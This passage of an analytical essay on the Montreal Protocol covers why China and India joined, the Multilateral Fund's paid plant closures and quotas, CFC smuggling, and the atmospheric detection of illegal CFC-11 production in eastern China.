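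China's ministries disagreed about joining. The State Planning Commission opposed it because it thought China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs, and it feared slower economic growth. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried about its new factories and about China having to import the substitutes. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator manufacturers, wanted to join because otherwise the manufacturers could not sell their refrigerators in member countries. It told the commission that giving up CFCs would do little economic harm as long as substitutes were available.

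In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the National Environmental Protection Agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of joining. The ministries involved were preoccupied with Article 4. They eventually compromised, agreeing that China would join only after the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help. At the first meeting of the parties, in Helsinki in 1989, the Chinese delegation proposed an international fund.

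China and India then lobbied together for the fund. They argued that industrialized countries had caused most of the damage and should pay most of the cost, and that poor countries had more urgent problems, such as poverty and disease. China was already the developing world's largest producer and consumer of these chemicals and could easily expand, so the industrialized countries had reason to listen. China ratified the amended treaty in June 1991, a year after the London meeting. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) also dates China's membership and its acceptance of the London terms to 1991.

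China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, although the ban on such goods was not due until 1993. Manufacturers that had switched to CFC-free technology increased their exports over the same period. This suggests that foreign buyers were already turning away from CFCs. If so, membership alone would not have won them back. Manufacturers also needed new equipment, which the fund could help pay for. The Ministry of Light Industry therefore had good reason to want both membership and the money.

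### India's terms

India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs when it first resisted the treaty, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It wanted access to CFC substitutes as well as the fund. Developing countries asked for technology on "preferential and non-commercial terms", but the industrialized countries promised only "fair and most favourable conditions", which left the technology's owners free to charge for it. India got the money but not the rule it wanted on technology, and it joined in 1992, before the export ban began.

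India had a large population but still a tiny market for CFCs, about 3 grams per person in 1986. Its new producers were counting on foreign customers, but from January 1990 treaty members could not buy CFCs from non-members. While India stayed outside the treaty, its producers lost another customer each time a developing country joined. As a member, India could supply other developing countries until 2010.

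For India's CFC producers, the ban on the chemicals was a more serious threat than the ban on refrigerators. The objection about large home markets applies less to India than to China, at least in the short run. However, accounts of India's decision stress aid and technology, and it is only an inference that the producers' exports influenced the government.

### Which instrument did most?

Zhao and Ortolano call the fund the "dominant incentive" for China. Their evidence comes partly from interviews with Chinese officials in 1997, when several ministries were receiving or hoping for its money, so the officials may have overstated its importance in hindsight. Better evidence is that the ministries had made aid a condition of joining before the fund existed.

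Even that does not prove that China would have stayed out without payment. A government that already intends to join for trade reasons can still gain by demanding payment first. The industrialized countries could not tell whether China and India were bluffing, and $80 million over three years was a small enough sum that they had little reason to test them by refusing to pay.

The timing suggests that the fund persuaded developing countries to join, since the trade bans and the grace period had attracted few of them before 1990 and many joined soon afterwards. But a country that cared only about trade would also have waited until the early 1990s, because the export and product bans were both due in 1993. China and India joined in time to avoid those bans.

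Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits both the payments and the threat of trade restrictions, and says the threat was so credible that nobody had to carry it out. This makes its effect hard to measure, because an unused sanction leaves little evidence. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Wagner which found that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify, as the tipping-point argument predicts. South Korea is a useful comparison because it joined in 1992 with $13.5 billion of electronics exports to protect and, according to the OECD, later agreed to a request not to draw on the fund.

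China joined the treaty in 1991, but by the early 2000s it still had not ratified the Copenhagen amendment of 1992, which covered the pesticide methyl bromide. The environmental agency wanted to ratify, but the Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly feared that giving up the pesticide would harm farming and tobacco growing. The government wanted to test the alternatives under Chinese conditions first, but it could get little money for such tests until it ratified. The trade threat was also much weaker this time, because the parties had not banned imports of crops grown with methyl bromide, so no Chinese exporter stood to lose a foreign market. The environmental agency could not win the argument because it had no industry ally like the refrigerator makers.

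The trade bans probably did the most to bring in exporters like South Korea and the many small countries that depended on imported CFCs. They also gave the treaty's supporters in China their best argument. But the fund most likely determined when and on what terms China joined, and probably India too. The grace period was not enough to attract either country, but without it the fund would have had to be much larger.

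The markets that mattered most to exporters were already in the treaty when China and India joined. The OECD therefore exaggerates the two countries' role when it suggests that the fund brought them in and that their membership then made it too costly for others to stay out. The greater danger of their absence was that they could have supplied CFCs to any country that preferred to stay outside. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people among them, had not joined, and none was a significant producer. The treaty had 170 members by the time DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* was published in 2000.

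Paying countries to join created a new problem of making sure that the industrialized countries paid. Barrett argues that this became the hard part of cooperation for them, rather than cutting their own emissions. By December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Some experts suspected that the industrialized countries had become slower to pay once the developing countries had joined. China feared the same and pushed to phase out its chemicals early, while money was still available.

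### The 1995–97 baseline

The terms of membership also gave the new producers a reason to expand. Industrialized countries had to cut from their 1986 levels, which they couldn't inflate because that year was over when they signed. The limits for Article 5 countries depended on their average for 1995 to 1997, which were still in the future, so expanding before or during those years could raise their limits.

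Suppose that a country made an extra 1,000 tonnes of CFCs in each of those three years. Its later limits would rise as follows:

| Period | Limit as a share of the baseline | Extra production allowed |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 to 2004 | 100% | 5,500 tonnes |
| 2005 and 2006 | 50% | 1,000 tonnes |
| 2007 to 2009 | 15% | 450 tonnes |
| Total | | 6,950 tonnes |

Under the treaty, each extra tonne a country produced in the baseline years thus gave it the right to make 2.3 tonnes later. But a company would benefit fully only if its government divided the national limit according to past output.

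A 1986 baseline would have removed the incentive, but China would have been very unlikely to join on those terms. The baseline would have frozen its CFC production at 15,100 tonnes or less, under a third of its eventual limit.

Growing demand explains the expansion of Chinese production better than an attempt to raise the baseline, for which there is little evidence. If producers had been trying to raise it, output should have peaked between 1995 and 1997 and then dropped, but it peaked in 1998, when extra production no longer counted. The government had also set targets for 1996 that were far below actual output, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to inflate the figures.

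Combined production in the other Article 5 countries fell by a quarter, from an average of about 61,500 tonnes in the baseline years to 45,800 in 1998, which looks more suspicious because they could have raised output to get a higher baseline. But South Korea's share of that fall came during the Asian financial crisis, Brazil was closing its industry, and some countries may not have reported their production. India's producers had a lot of idle capacity and would have run their plants harder if they had been trying to raise the baseline.

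Idle plants could still be valuable if compensation depended on capacity. The OECD reports that the prospect of payment led to a "rapid acquisition" of production capacity, but it names no country and gives no figures. India's surplus plants may be an example, though its producers' failed export plans could explain the surplus just as well.

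## Paying plants to close

A company that builds a plant hoping to be paid to close it will probably exaggerate the plant's value, so the Multilateral Fund sent in auditors before settling on a price. Its executive committee adopted standard terms for these audits in 1995. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010) contains a later version for HCFC plants, with much the same procedure.

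The auditors visit a representative sample of plants and record their capacity, past output, costs and profit margins. If a plant makes far less than it could, they have to find out why. They also estimate how many more years the equipment could run, because the owner loses only the profits from those years. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes a year at a profit of 20 cents per kilogram, or $200,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, ten more years of this profit are worth about $1.2 million today. If the equipment will last only three more years, the figure drops to about $500,000.

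### The terms

The fund makes its contract with the government, not with the companies. The contract caps national production for each year and divides the payment into instalments. Under the standard text for HCFC agreements, which UNEP reprints, a country normally gets an instalment only after an independent check shows that it kept to its limits. It must also have reported on its progress, submitted a plan for the next stage and spent more than a fifth of the previous instalment.

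An owner could restart an idle plant when prices rose, so switching it off was not enough. According to the UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, North Korea had to dismantle the reactor, the distillation towers, the tanks for finished products and the control equipment. UNIDO had to confirm that nobody could use any of it again.

Swing plants were harder to close because their owners could still legally make HCFC-22. India had to destroy a plant's key equipment within 18 months after the plant stopped making both CFCs and HCFCs, so a plant that still made HCFC-22 could stay intact. China and India promised not to divert HCFC production to CFCs, and to list their HCFC plants every year. This was a weaker safeguard than dismantling, because operators needed only about a week to switch.

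Under the standard text, a country that exceeds its ceiling loses its right to further instalments until it meets its obligations. The committee may also cut the payment by a fixed sum for every excess tonne. But this penalty falls on the government, while the company keeps the money from its extra sales, so the government needs its own way to punish companies. The threat also weakens over time, because the committee can withhold only what it hasn't yet paid. Penalties were not automatic either. According to UNEP, the committee set up a special group around 2009 to discuss when to impose them.

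### Halons first

China tried this approach on halons in 1998, a year before its CFC agreement. The fund now paid to phase out a whole industry under a "sector plan", instead of paying for one company's project at a time. The Chinese environmental agency decided which factories would close first.

It decided by auction. Each year, halon producers could offer to close all or part of their production for a price per kilogram, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The agency accepted the cheapest offers until that year's money ran out. In this invented example, it has $7 million to spend:

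| Factory | Output it offers to close (ODP tonnes) | Price per kilogram | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | $1.00 | $1.0 million | Accepted |
| B | 2,000 | $1.50 | $3.0 million | Accepted |
| C | 1,500 | $2.00 | $3.0 million | Accepted |
| D | 1,000 | $3.50 | $3.5 million | Can bid again next year |

Zhao and Ortolano argue that competition made companies bid close to their true costs. This is only partly convincing, because each winner received the price it had asked for. If a factory correctly guessed that the agency would accept offers of up to $2.00, it could ask for $1.99 and still win, even if its costs were lower. Bidding high was risky only because companies didn't know what their competitors would ask.

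The halon plan worked quickly. By 1999 China's halon production was about 44% below its 1995–97 average. The ceilings for 2004 allowed 11,970 ODP tonnes, 71% below that average, and production of halon 1211 was to end in 2006.

Halons were cheap to eliminate. By mid-2010 the fund had approved $78 million for halon projects in all countries, to eliminate about 64,100 ODP tonnes, or $1.22 per ODP kilogram. China's plan presumably accounted for most of this. The cost was low partly because halons have a high ozone-depleting potential, so each tonne of halon counts as several ODP tonnes.

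### China's CFC agreement

In 1999 the executive committee agreed to pay China $150 million to end CFC production by 2010. That figure is consistent with UNEP's accounts, which show that by mid-2010 the fund had approved $345 million for closing production worldwide. The total would cover China's $150 million, India's $82 million and $113 million for everything else.

The treaty limits in the table start from China's baseline of 47,004 ODP tonnes and include the extra 10% for supplying other developing countries.

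| Year | Treaty limit (ODP tonnes) | Ceiling in the agreement (ODP tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 51,704 | 25,300 |
| 2005 | 28,202 | 18,750 |
| 2006 | 28,202 | 13,500 |
| 2007 | 11,751 | 9,600 |
| 2008 | 11,751 | 7,400 |
| 2009 | 11,751 | 3,200 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 |

The agreement made the biggest difference in 2004, when it allowed less than half as much as the treaty did. It also replaced the treaty's sudden drops in 2005 and 2007 with a steadier decline, which gave refrigerator and foam makers more time to adjust. In 2007 and 2008 the ceilings were slightly above 7,051 tonnes, which was 15% of the baseline, so China could have used them in full only by exporting to other developing countries.

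A separate agreement limited the carbon tetrachloride that China could use to make CFCs. The 2009 limit was 5,042 ODP tonnes (about 4,580 actual tonnes) to make 3,200 tonnes of CFCs. This allowed 1.43 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride per tonne of CFCs, while the chemistry requires 1.12 tonnes for CFC-11 and 1.27 for CFC-12. An efficient plant could therefore have slightly exceeded its CFC limit without running out, but a plant that doubled its output would have needed an illegal source of carbon tetrachloride.

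In 2004 the committee approved a faster phase-out. China banned CFC production from July 1, 2007, and ordered companies to demolish their equipment by August 15, according to China Dialogue's *China to ban CFCs*. The World Bank reports that the country closed its last six CFC plants on July 1, two and a half years ahead of the treaty's deadline. China gave up at least the 10,600 tonnes it could have made in 2008 and 2009 under the original schedule.

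China had already shut 31 CFC and halon factories by then, according to Global Policy Forum. Adding the last six gives 37, the number usually given for China's CFC producers. Since the 31 included halon factories, some of the 37 may have made only halons.

Some capacity survived for medical inhalers, so "last six" is not quite accurate. In 2010 the committee changed its agreements with China and India to let them export pharmaceutical-grade CFCs, which they could do only if they still had working plants. Auditors had to check each step, from the inhaler maker's order to the destruction of any gas that was not pure enough. China received similar permission for 2014.

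### Thirty-seven companies under one ceiling

A national ceiling had little effect unless the government could divide it among dozens of producers and make them comply. The government had failed to do this with its early circulars, and China had missed its own 1996 targets by a wide margin.

Until 1997 the government also left out the local environmental bureaus, although officials sometimes asked them to approve finished projects they had never heard of. One bureau refused to certify a project until the company improved its environmental protection, which caused a six-month delay. The manager suspected that the bureau was punishing him for not telling it about the project earlier.

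From 1997 some bureaus did more than inspect companies. Zhejiang's bureau surveyed the province's producers and users, while Shanghai's took charge of replacing ozone-depleting solvents. The central government also began to use stronger measures than circulars, and in 1997 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for limits on the production, import and use of CFCs and halons.

The national office in charge of the phase-out grew too. By 1999 it had more than 40 employees, half of them temporary, when the whole environmental agency had only about 200. Zhao and Ortolano found that the office's officials valued their control over the fund's money and their chances to train and travel abroad. Both depended on China meeting its targets, so the officials had their own reasons to make the phase-out work.

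Under the CFC agreement, the government gave producers quotas and reduced the total each year. A producer could sell its quota to another company or to the government. For example, a small plant with a quota of 500 tonnes might earn 5 cents per kilogram, or $25,000 a year, while a larger plant could earn 15 cents per kilogram on the same quantity, or $75,000. Both gain if the small plant sells that year's quota for $50,000 and shuts down. National output stays the same, but inspectors have one fewer plant to visit.

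Shrinking quotas also pushed small plants to close. In 2006 the national ceiling of 13,500 tonnes, divided equally among 37 companies, would have allowed each 365 tonnes, too little for most to run efficiently. The same ceiling would have allowed 2,250 tonnes for each of the six plants that remained the next year.

China also monitored CFC production at the plants and agreed to continue until 2010. For halon 1301, officials were to check production and sales records on site every quarter. The government also promised tougher punishments for illegal production: confiscation of the proceeds and a fine of several times their value by December 2008, and prison terms by December 2009. Those dates came after the closures of July 2007, so the new punishments can't explain why registered producers had obeyed. They were more useful against companies that might start production illegally.

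Zhao and Ortolano credit the quotas and auctions with much of the drop in production from 1998. Halon and CFC projects under the sector plans finished on time, while the earlier single-company projects had usually run late. In 1999 China's CFC consumption was 17% below the treaty limit. But the local bureaus, the quotas, the new money and the treaty's first binding limit all arrived within about two years, and the targets China missed in 1996 had been voluntary, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

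### India and the smaller producers

India reached its agreement in November 1999, after four years of bargaining. It had asked for $250 million, and the World Bank had estimated the cost at $179 million, according to Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000). The committee approved $82 million over ten years, a figure the Indian government confirmed in an answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. The money was for the four CFC producers, and Down To Earth expected them to spend it on developing alternatives.

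The yearly production limits in India's ozone rules of 2000 came from this agreement, according to the Ministry of Environment and Forests.

India ended CFC production on August 1, 2008, 17 months early, according to Lok Sabha's *Emission of Chlorofluorocarbon Gases* (2015). Little production remained by then, because the limit for that year was only 690 tonnes, mainly for inhalers. The committee approved these terms at its last meeting of 2008, apparently after production had ended. India also agreed to export 1,228 tonnes by the end of 2009, so its CFCs could still reach other countries for more than a year after its plants closed. Indian inhaler makers used CFCs until December 2012.

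The other agreements followed the same model on a smaller scale. Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, paid to close plants there.

| Country | Agreement | CFC ceilings (tonnes) | End of CFC production | Agency responsible for checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1999, accelerated 2004 | 25,300 in 2004, falling each year | July 2007, except for inhalers | World Bank |
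| India | 1999, accelerated 2008 | 690 in 2008 | August 2008, except for inhalers | World Bank |
| Argentina | 2002, accelerated 2007 | 1,645 in 2006; 686 in 2007 | January 2008 | World Bank |
| North Korea | 2002 | Closure dates for each plant | 2003 (scheduled) | UNIDO |
| Mexico | 2003 | 22,000 in total for 2003–05 | By 2006 | UNIDO |
| Venezuela | 2004 | 4,400 in 2004; 2,913 in 2005 and 2006 | By 2007 | World Bank |
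| Romania | 2005 | 0 from 2005 | By 2005 | UNIDO |
| Russia | Separate funding | – | December 2000 | – |

About $113 million of the fund's $345 million did not go to China's and India's main agreements, so Argentina, Mexico, Venezuela, Romania and North Korea together received at most that much. They probably received less, because the $113 million also had to pay for accelerated closures and for plants that made other substances.

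Mexico's agreement was unusually flexible. Its producer could spread production of 22,000 tonnes over three years as it liked, as long as the country stayed within the treaty's limit each year. In return, Mexico gave up more than half of the 46,600 tonnes that the treaty would have let it make from 2003 to 2009.

### The cost per kilogram

One way to compare the two largest agreements is to divide each payment by the country's annual output before the phase-out:

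| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $150 million | $82 million |
| Annual output | 47,004 tonnes (1995–97) | about 20,200 tonnes (1998) |
| Cost per kilogram of annual output | $3.19 | $4.06 |

The Indian figure is less certain because India's output is an estimate. edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs* puts India's share of 1999 production in developing and transition countries at 12%, which would be only about 13,900 tonnes. But edie also reports that 71% of that production was by then due to end. If the 71% included China and Russia, India must have made about 18,800 tonnes, and the cost was $4.36 per kilogram. The 12% may have been India's share of world production instead.

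Closing India's plants probably cost more per kilogram than closing China's, since the rates would have been equal only if India had made about 25,700 tonnes a year. India's four large producers may have bargained harder than China's dozens of small ones, or their plants may have been newer and more profitable. But China's agreement may have held India's price down. At the Chinese rate, India would have received about $64 million, and the committee settled much closer to that than to the $250 million India had asked for, which came to more than $12 per kilogram.

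Annual output says little about whether the price was reasonable, because the fund was paying for the CFCs that China would no longer make. If China's ceilings fell in a straight line from its actual output in 1999 to the 2004 level, the original schedule allowed about 218,000 tonnes from 2000 to 2009. The cost of each kilogram given up depends on what China would have done without the agreement:

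| Without the agreement, China would have made | Output in 2000–09 (tonnes) | Output given up (tonnes) | Cost per kilogram given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty limit, without the extra 10% | 303,000 | 85,000 | $1.77 |
| The treaty limit, with the extra 10% | 350,000 | 132,000 | $1.14 |
| 47,004 tonnes every year | 470,000 | 252,000 | $0.60 |

American producers received roughly $1.60 per kilogram of CFCs in 1987. If China would have obeyed the treaty anyway, the fund paid close to the full price of the gas, far more than a producer's profit. If China would have kept its plants running, the fund paid much less per kilogram. Counting another five years of avoided production would halve the last figure in the table to about 30 cents. The second assumption seems fairer because China joined the treaty on condition that others cover its costs.

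### Objections to paying

Paying a company to stop causing damage reverses the usual principle that polluters should pay. Western producers received no such payments, though they profited from higher prices when governments restricted supply. The money also went to the companies that were easiest to reach. More than 1,000 small Chinese foam makers got nothing in the 1990s, and many had never heard of the fund or of the need to use fewer CFCs. The case for paying is mainly practical, because without payment China and India might well have stayed outside the treaty and kept expanding production.

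Payments to companies that built plants after learning of the treaty are harder to defend. Indian producers were still buying CFC technology in the late 1980s, and a decade later their industry received $82 million. The fund limited this problem by generally refusing to pay for factories built after mid-1995, but companies could still be paid for plants built between 1987 and 1995, when much of the expansion took place. The fund later set a similar cutoff of September 2007 for some companies that used HCFCs.

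The fund also paid for the closure of plants that made little or nothing. Romania's 2005 agreement covered 4,750 tonnes of CFC capacity, although the country had reported almost no production in 1998. North Korea had closed its CFC-113 line in May 2001, the year before the committee approved payment for it. In China, the 14 plants on the 1999 closure list could make about 22,600 tonnes a year, but national output fell by only 10,000 tonnes in 1999. Either much of the closed capacity had been idle, other plants made up some of the loss, or the closures came late in the year.

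Some of this money was probably wasted, because a worn-out plant with no customers would have stayed closed anyway. But an idle plant in working order could have become profitable again as legal supply shrank. Dismantling a plant was insurance against a restart, so it was worth paying for only if a restart was realistic. The auditors' estimates of a plant's condition and remaining life therefore mattered as much as its past output.

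### One government or many companies?

The fund might have paid less if it had dealt directly with each Chinese producer, because small companies would have competed for its money. Instead, China negotiated as a single seller, and its government used competition among the producers to reduce its own costs. In 2008, after the closures, the committee let China go on using money left over from the project, which suggests that closing the plants had cost less than expected.

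But a contract with 37 companies would not have stopped another company from opening a plant. Only the Chinese government could ban new plants, limit national output and send in the police. If it failed, the fund could withhold the next instalment for the whole industry, which gave officials in Beijing a reason to care about an 800-tonne plant in Zhejiang. The fund has kept this approach for HCFCs, promising China up to $385 million to end their production, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*.

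The main weakness of relying on a government is that outsiders depend on it for much of what they know about the industry. The World Bank checked China's production, but it also managed the project, so it had an interest in reporting success. UNEP (2012) evaluated the fund and found that every developing country that reported its 2010 consumption had met the CFC deadline, and it concluded that verification helped. That is a strong record for the plants and sales that governments knew about. But neither government reports nor auditors' visits would have revealed an unregistered plant, and researchers later traced new emissions of CFC-11 to eastern China.

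## Smuggling and illegal production

In the mid-1990s, before secret plants became an enforcement problem for the treaty, smugglers could buy new CFCs from factories that operated openly in Russia, China or India and ship them to countries where production had ended.

### Prices and deadlines

Smuggling was profitable because countries had different deadlines for ending CFC production. European producers had to stop in 1995, except for exempted uses, while China could continue until 2010. In 2023 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that works undercover, published *Crime and Crime Again*, a history of the illegal trade. The history puts the price of CFC-12 in the 1990s at $2 per kilogram in China and $35 in the European Union, where sellers passed off smuggled CFC-12 as recycled.

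Tax mattered more in the United States. In 1995 a 30-pound cylinder of CFCs cost $70 in Europe and $242 in America, according to the campaign group Ozone Action in The Roanoke Times. American duties and excise taxes came to almost $6 a pound, or nearly $180 a cylinder, which accounts for the whole $172 difference. American companies could still make CFCs that year, so the early smugglers were mainly evading tax.

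Estimates of the trade vary considerably. The table combines figures from The Roanoke Times, Down To Earth, the Environmental Investigation Agency and *Unfinished Business*, Clark and Newman's 2001 report for the agency.

| Market | Estimated illegal imports | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1994–95 | 7,500–15,000 tonnes (CFC-12 only) | US authorities |
| United States, per year | 22,000 US tons (about 20,000 tonnes) | Ozone Action |
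| European Union, per year | 10,000–20,000 tonnes | Industry analysts |
| World, per year | about 20,000 tonnes | Clark and Newman |
| World, per year | about 30,000 tonnes | Down To Earth |

If the US authorities' figure covers both years together, their estimate and the European one add up to between 14,000 and 27,500 tonnes a year. That fits a world total of 20,000 tonnes, about an eighth of the CFC production that governments reported for 1996. Ozone Action's figure is probably too high, because it would leave almost nothing of that total for Europe.

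### From Russia to China

Russia was the main source at first. Down To Earth reports that seven Russian factories had a combined quota of 52,700 tonnes for 1996 and probably supplied most of the 30,000 tonnes that smugglers handled each year. But Russia reported making only 16,770 tonnes in 1996. Either Russia made far more than it reported, exporters were selling old stocks, or the smuggling estimate was too high.

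Many smugglers labelled their CFCs as recycled, because governments controlled recycled CFCs less strictly. In 1995 the European Commission allowed a company based in Britain to import 2,000 tonnes of CFCs labelled as recycled from Russia. The label was implausible, because Russia was still making new CFCs and gave nobody an incentive to recover old ones. The Independent reported that Britain imported 3,800 tonnes of Russian CFCs in six months, before the British government had set penalties for smuggling.

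Some of the gas went on to the United States. Brokers declared that it was bound for Latin America or the Caribbean, then sold it to American buyers. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes this way, and its manager received a five-year prison sentence.

China then replaced Russia as the main source. Its CFC output had grown from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. Over three years a German company, Taifun, imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China under the name of a legal substitute. It told customers that the gas came from German military stockpiles. A Belgian buyer became suspicious when cylinders arrived with Chinese markings, and tests showed that the gas was too pure to have been recycled.

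At the prices above, the CFCs alone would have sold for about $21 million more than they cost in China (650,000 kg × $33). Taifun's director received a suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000, roughly 1% of that sum. The company would have had to share the profit with other dealers, but the penalty was still small.

Chinese exporters learned from such cases. One told the agency's undercover investigators that his company lowered the purity of new CFC-12 to make it look recycled. The company later offered to label CFC-12 as HCFC-22, and in 2005, after changing its name, it offered to label it as HFC-134a.

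India was a smaller source of smuggled CFCs. Minnesota Daily reported that American officials named it alongside Russia and China, and that smugglers had moved their main route from Florida to the Mexican border. Some Indian brokers dealt in Chinese gas, so gas seized from Indian sellers was not necessarily made in India.

### Licences for trade

In 1997 governments agreed that every country should license its imports and exports, including those of used and recycled gas. Customs officers could then seize any shipment without a licence. Clark and Newman argue that licensing should have come much earlier. By October 2001 only 63 countries had ratified the 1997 agreement.

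Ordinary police work was also effective. In 1995 the United States set up a task force of customs, FBI and environmental officials. Between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 defendants pleaded guilty or lost in court, and the courts imposed $40 million in fines. The European Union banned most sales and uses of CFCs, which made illegal supplies easier to spot.

Smugglers turned to developing countries after those countries' own freeze began in July 1999. India taxed CFC imports at 54% and Nepal taxed them at 5%, so traders shipped the gas to Nepal through Indian ports and carried it back into India, often on handcarts. About 880 tonnes entered India illegally between early 1999 and 2000, equal to 12% of the country's annual consumption. Nepal introduced licences in 2001 and set an import limit of 26 tonnes, but its traders already held bank documents to import 368 tonnes.

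Most of the CFCs smuggled through Nepal came from Europe's few remaining plants, which could still legally supply developing countries. One of the largest, in the Netherlands, sold about 80% of its output to local brokers, after which the gas was hard to trace.

*ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), a study for the treaty's members, estimated that smugglers still moved 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. Many countries had no export licences, and the treaty did not require licences for goods in transit. Customs departments rarely checked whether one country's recorded exports matched another's recorded imports. In 2004 the worldwide totals for recorded CFC exports and imports differed by almost 13%.

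Checking CFC shipments would have been manageable, because about 100 of the 132 countries that used CFCs without making them received less than one container a month. A voluntary system launched in 2006 now lets officials in importing and exporting countries consult each other before a shipment leaves. But governments did not carry out most of the study's longer-term proposals, such as a central office to compare trade records.

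Trade controls could not have stopped the illegal production that followed, because a company that sells its CFCs to a nearby factory does not have to take them through customs.

### A slower decline

After the 2010 deadline, old foam and equipment should have been the only large source of CFC-11, and they release a little less each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Its concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

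A rough calculation shows how a slower decline reveals emissions. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about 1/57.5 of all CFC-11 each year. If the total falls by less than that, new emissions must have made up the difference:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the total

One ppt corresponds to roughly 24,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in the whole atmosphere.

| | 2002–2012 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
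| Average concentration | about 247 ppt | about 230 ppt |
| Total in the atmosphere | 5.9 million tonnes | 5.5 million tonnes |
| Destroyed each year | 103,000 tonnes | 96,000 tonnes |
| Yearly change in the total | −50,000 tonnes | −24,000 tonnes |
| Implied yearly emissions | 53,000 tonnes | 72,000 tonnes |

Montzka and colleagues used more detailed models and slightly different years. They estimated that emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year.

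The calculation assumes that the atmosphere kept destroying and mixing the gas at the same rate. Changes in stratospheric winds could also have slowed the decline, and the team's simulations suggested that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half their main estimate. But winds could not explain the whole slowdown. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a northern source, and the simulations reproduced this growth only when emissions rose.

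Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii suggested that the extra CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. From 2013, autumn air with more CFC-11 also contained more HCFC-22 and other industrial gases, and weather data showed that such air had passed over that region. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. The team concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

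### Two stations near China

A year later Matt Rigby and colleagues found the source of about half the increase. They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and on Hateruma, in southern Japan, where CFC-11 concentrations jumped whenever polluted air arrived from certain directions. The jumps became larger after 2012. The team ran weather models to work out which areas the polluted air had crossed.

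*How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, a Dialogue Earth article by members of the research team, reports that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase was at least 40% to 60% of the global rise, and most of it came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) later put the share at 60 ± 40%. The evidence that eastern China was a major source is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact share.

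The result depended partly on luck. The researchers wrote in Dialogue Earth that they could not have identified the main sources if these had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China. They also had no station with a detailed view of India, Russia, South America or most of Africa.

### What the foam makers said

Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency interviewed 21 Chinese foam companies. Eighteen of them, spread over ten provinces, said they used CFC-11 as their main gas for making foam. Traders and buyers told the agency that most of China's rigid-foam industry did the same.

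The companies had a clear motive to switch back to CFC-11, because China began to restrict HCFC-141b, the legal foam gas, in 2013, which raised its price. The switch required only small changes to the recipe. Yang adds that stricter building standards for fire safety and energy efficiency also encouraged it, according to the agency. Suppliers often sold CFC-11 already mixed with other foam ingredients, so an inspector had to test the mixture to find it.

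At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China objected that the agency had relied on unverified claims from social media and had made "baseless accusations". Chinese officials had followed up on 19 companies named by the agency. They had found no evidence against nine, were awaiting tests on one and were still investigating the other nine. The delegation was more respectful of the atmospheric study, but suggested that scientists warn the countries concerned before publishing.

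From August to October 2018, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in the products of only ten, less than 1%. By contrast, 86% of the companies the agency interviewed had admitted using it. Neither figure is a good estimate for the whole industry. The agency's sample was small and probably not random. The official inspections began after weeks of publicity, which gave companies time to hide or use up their supplies.

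In 2016 environmental officials in Shandong had already written that the foam industry still used a large volume of illegally produced CFC-11. The treaty's other members learned of the problem from scientists two years later. In November 2018 China acknowledged that its monitoring of ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak".

### Large plants or small ones?

The UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated CFC-11 production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. This is much more than the rise in emissions because, for every 1,000 tonnes that escape while companies make rigid foam, at least 3,000 stay in the foam. An extra 13,000 tonnes of emissions would imply about 52,000 tonnes of production, close to China's total legal CFC output in its peak year, 1998.

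Chinese inspectors found nothing on that scale. In 2018 they reported two production sites, which together accounted for 29.9 tonnes. Yang counts three sites found during the enforcement campaigns, all small and underground, and takes this as a sign that companies had not widely returned to making CFCs. But the atmospheric evidence counts against this, and the few sites found give little indication of how many inspectors missed.

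The panel thought two kinds of plant were most likely. One was a large plant that normally made HCFC-22 or HFC-32. China was the only country that had enough spare capacity and could also have supplied enough carbon tetrachloride. But inspectors often visited its roughly 50 registered producers, and the panel eventually described secret production at an HCFC-22 plant as unlikely, though still among the most likely options.

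The other possibility was a "micro-plant" with minimal equipment, which could make CFC-11 good enough for foam. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summaries of presentations by members of the assessment panels* (2019), such plants could make 100 to 2,000 tonnes a year. The panel doubted that micro-plants alone had made everything, because there would have had to be so many:

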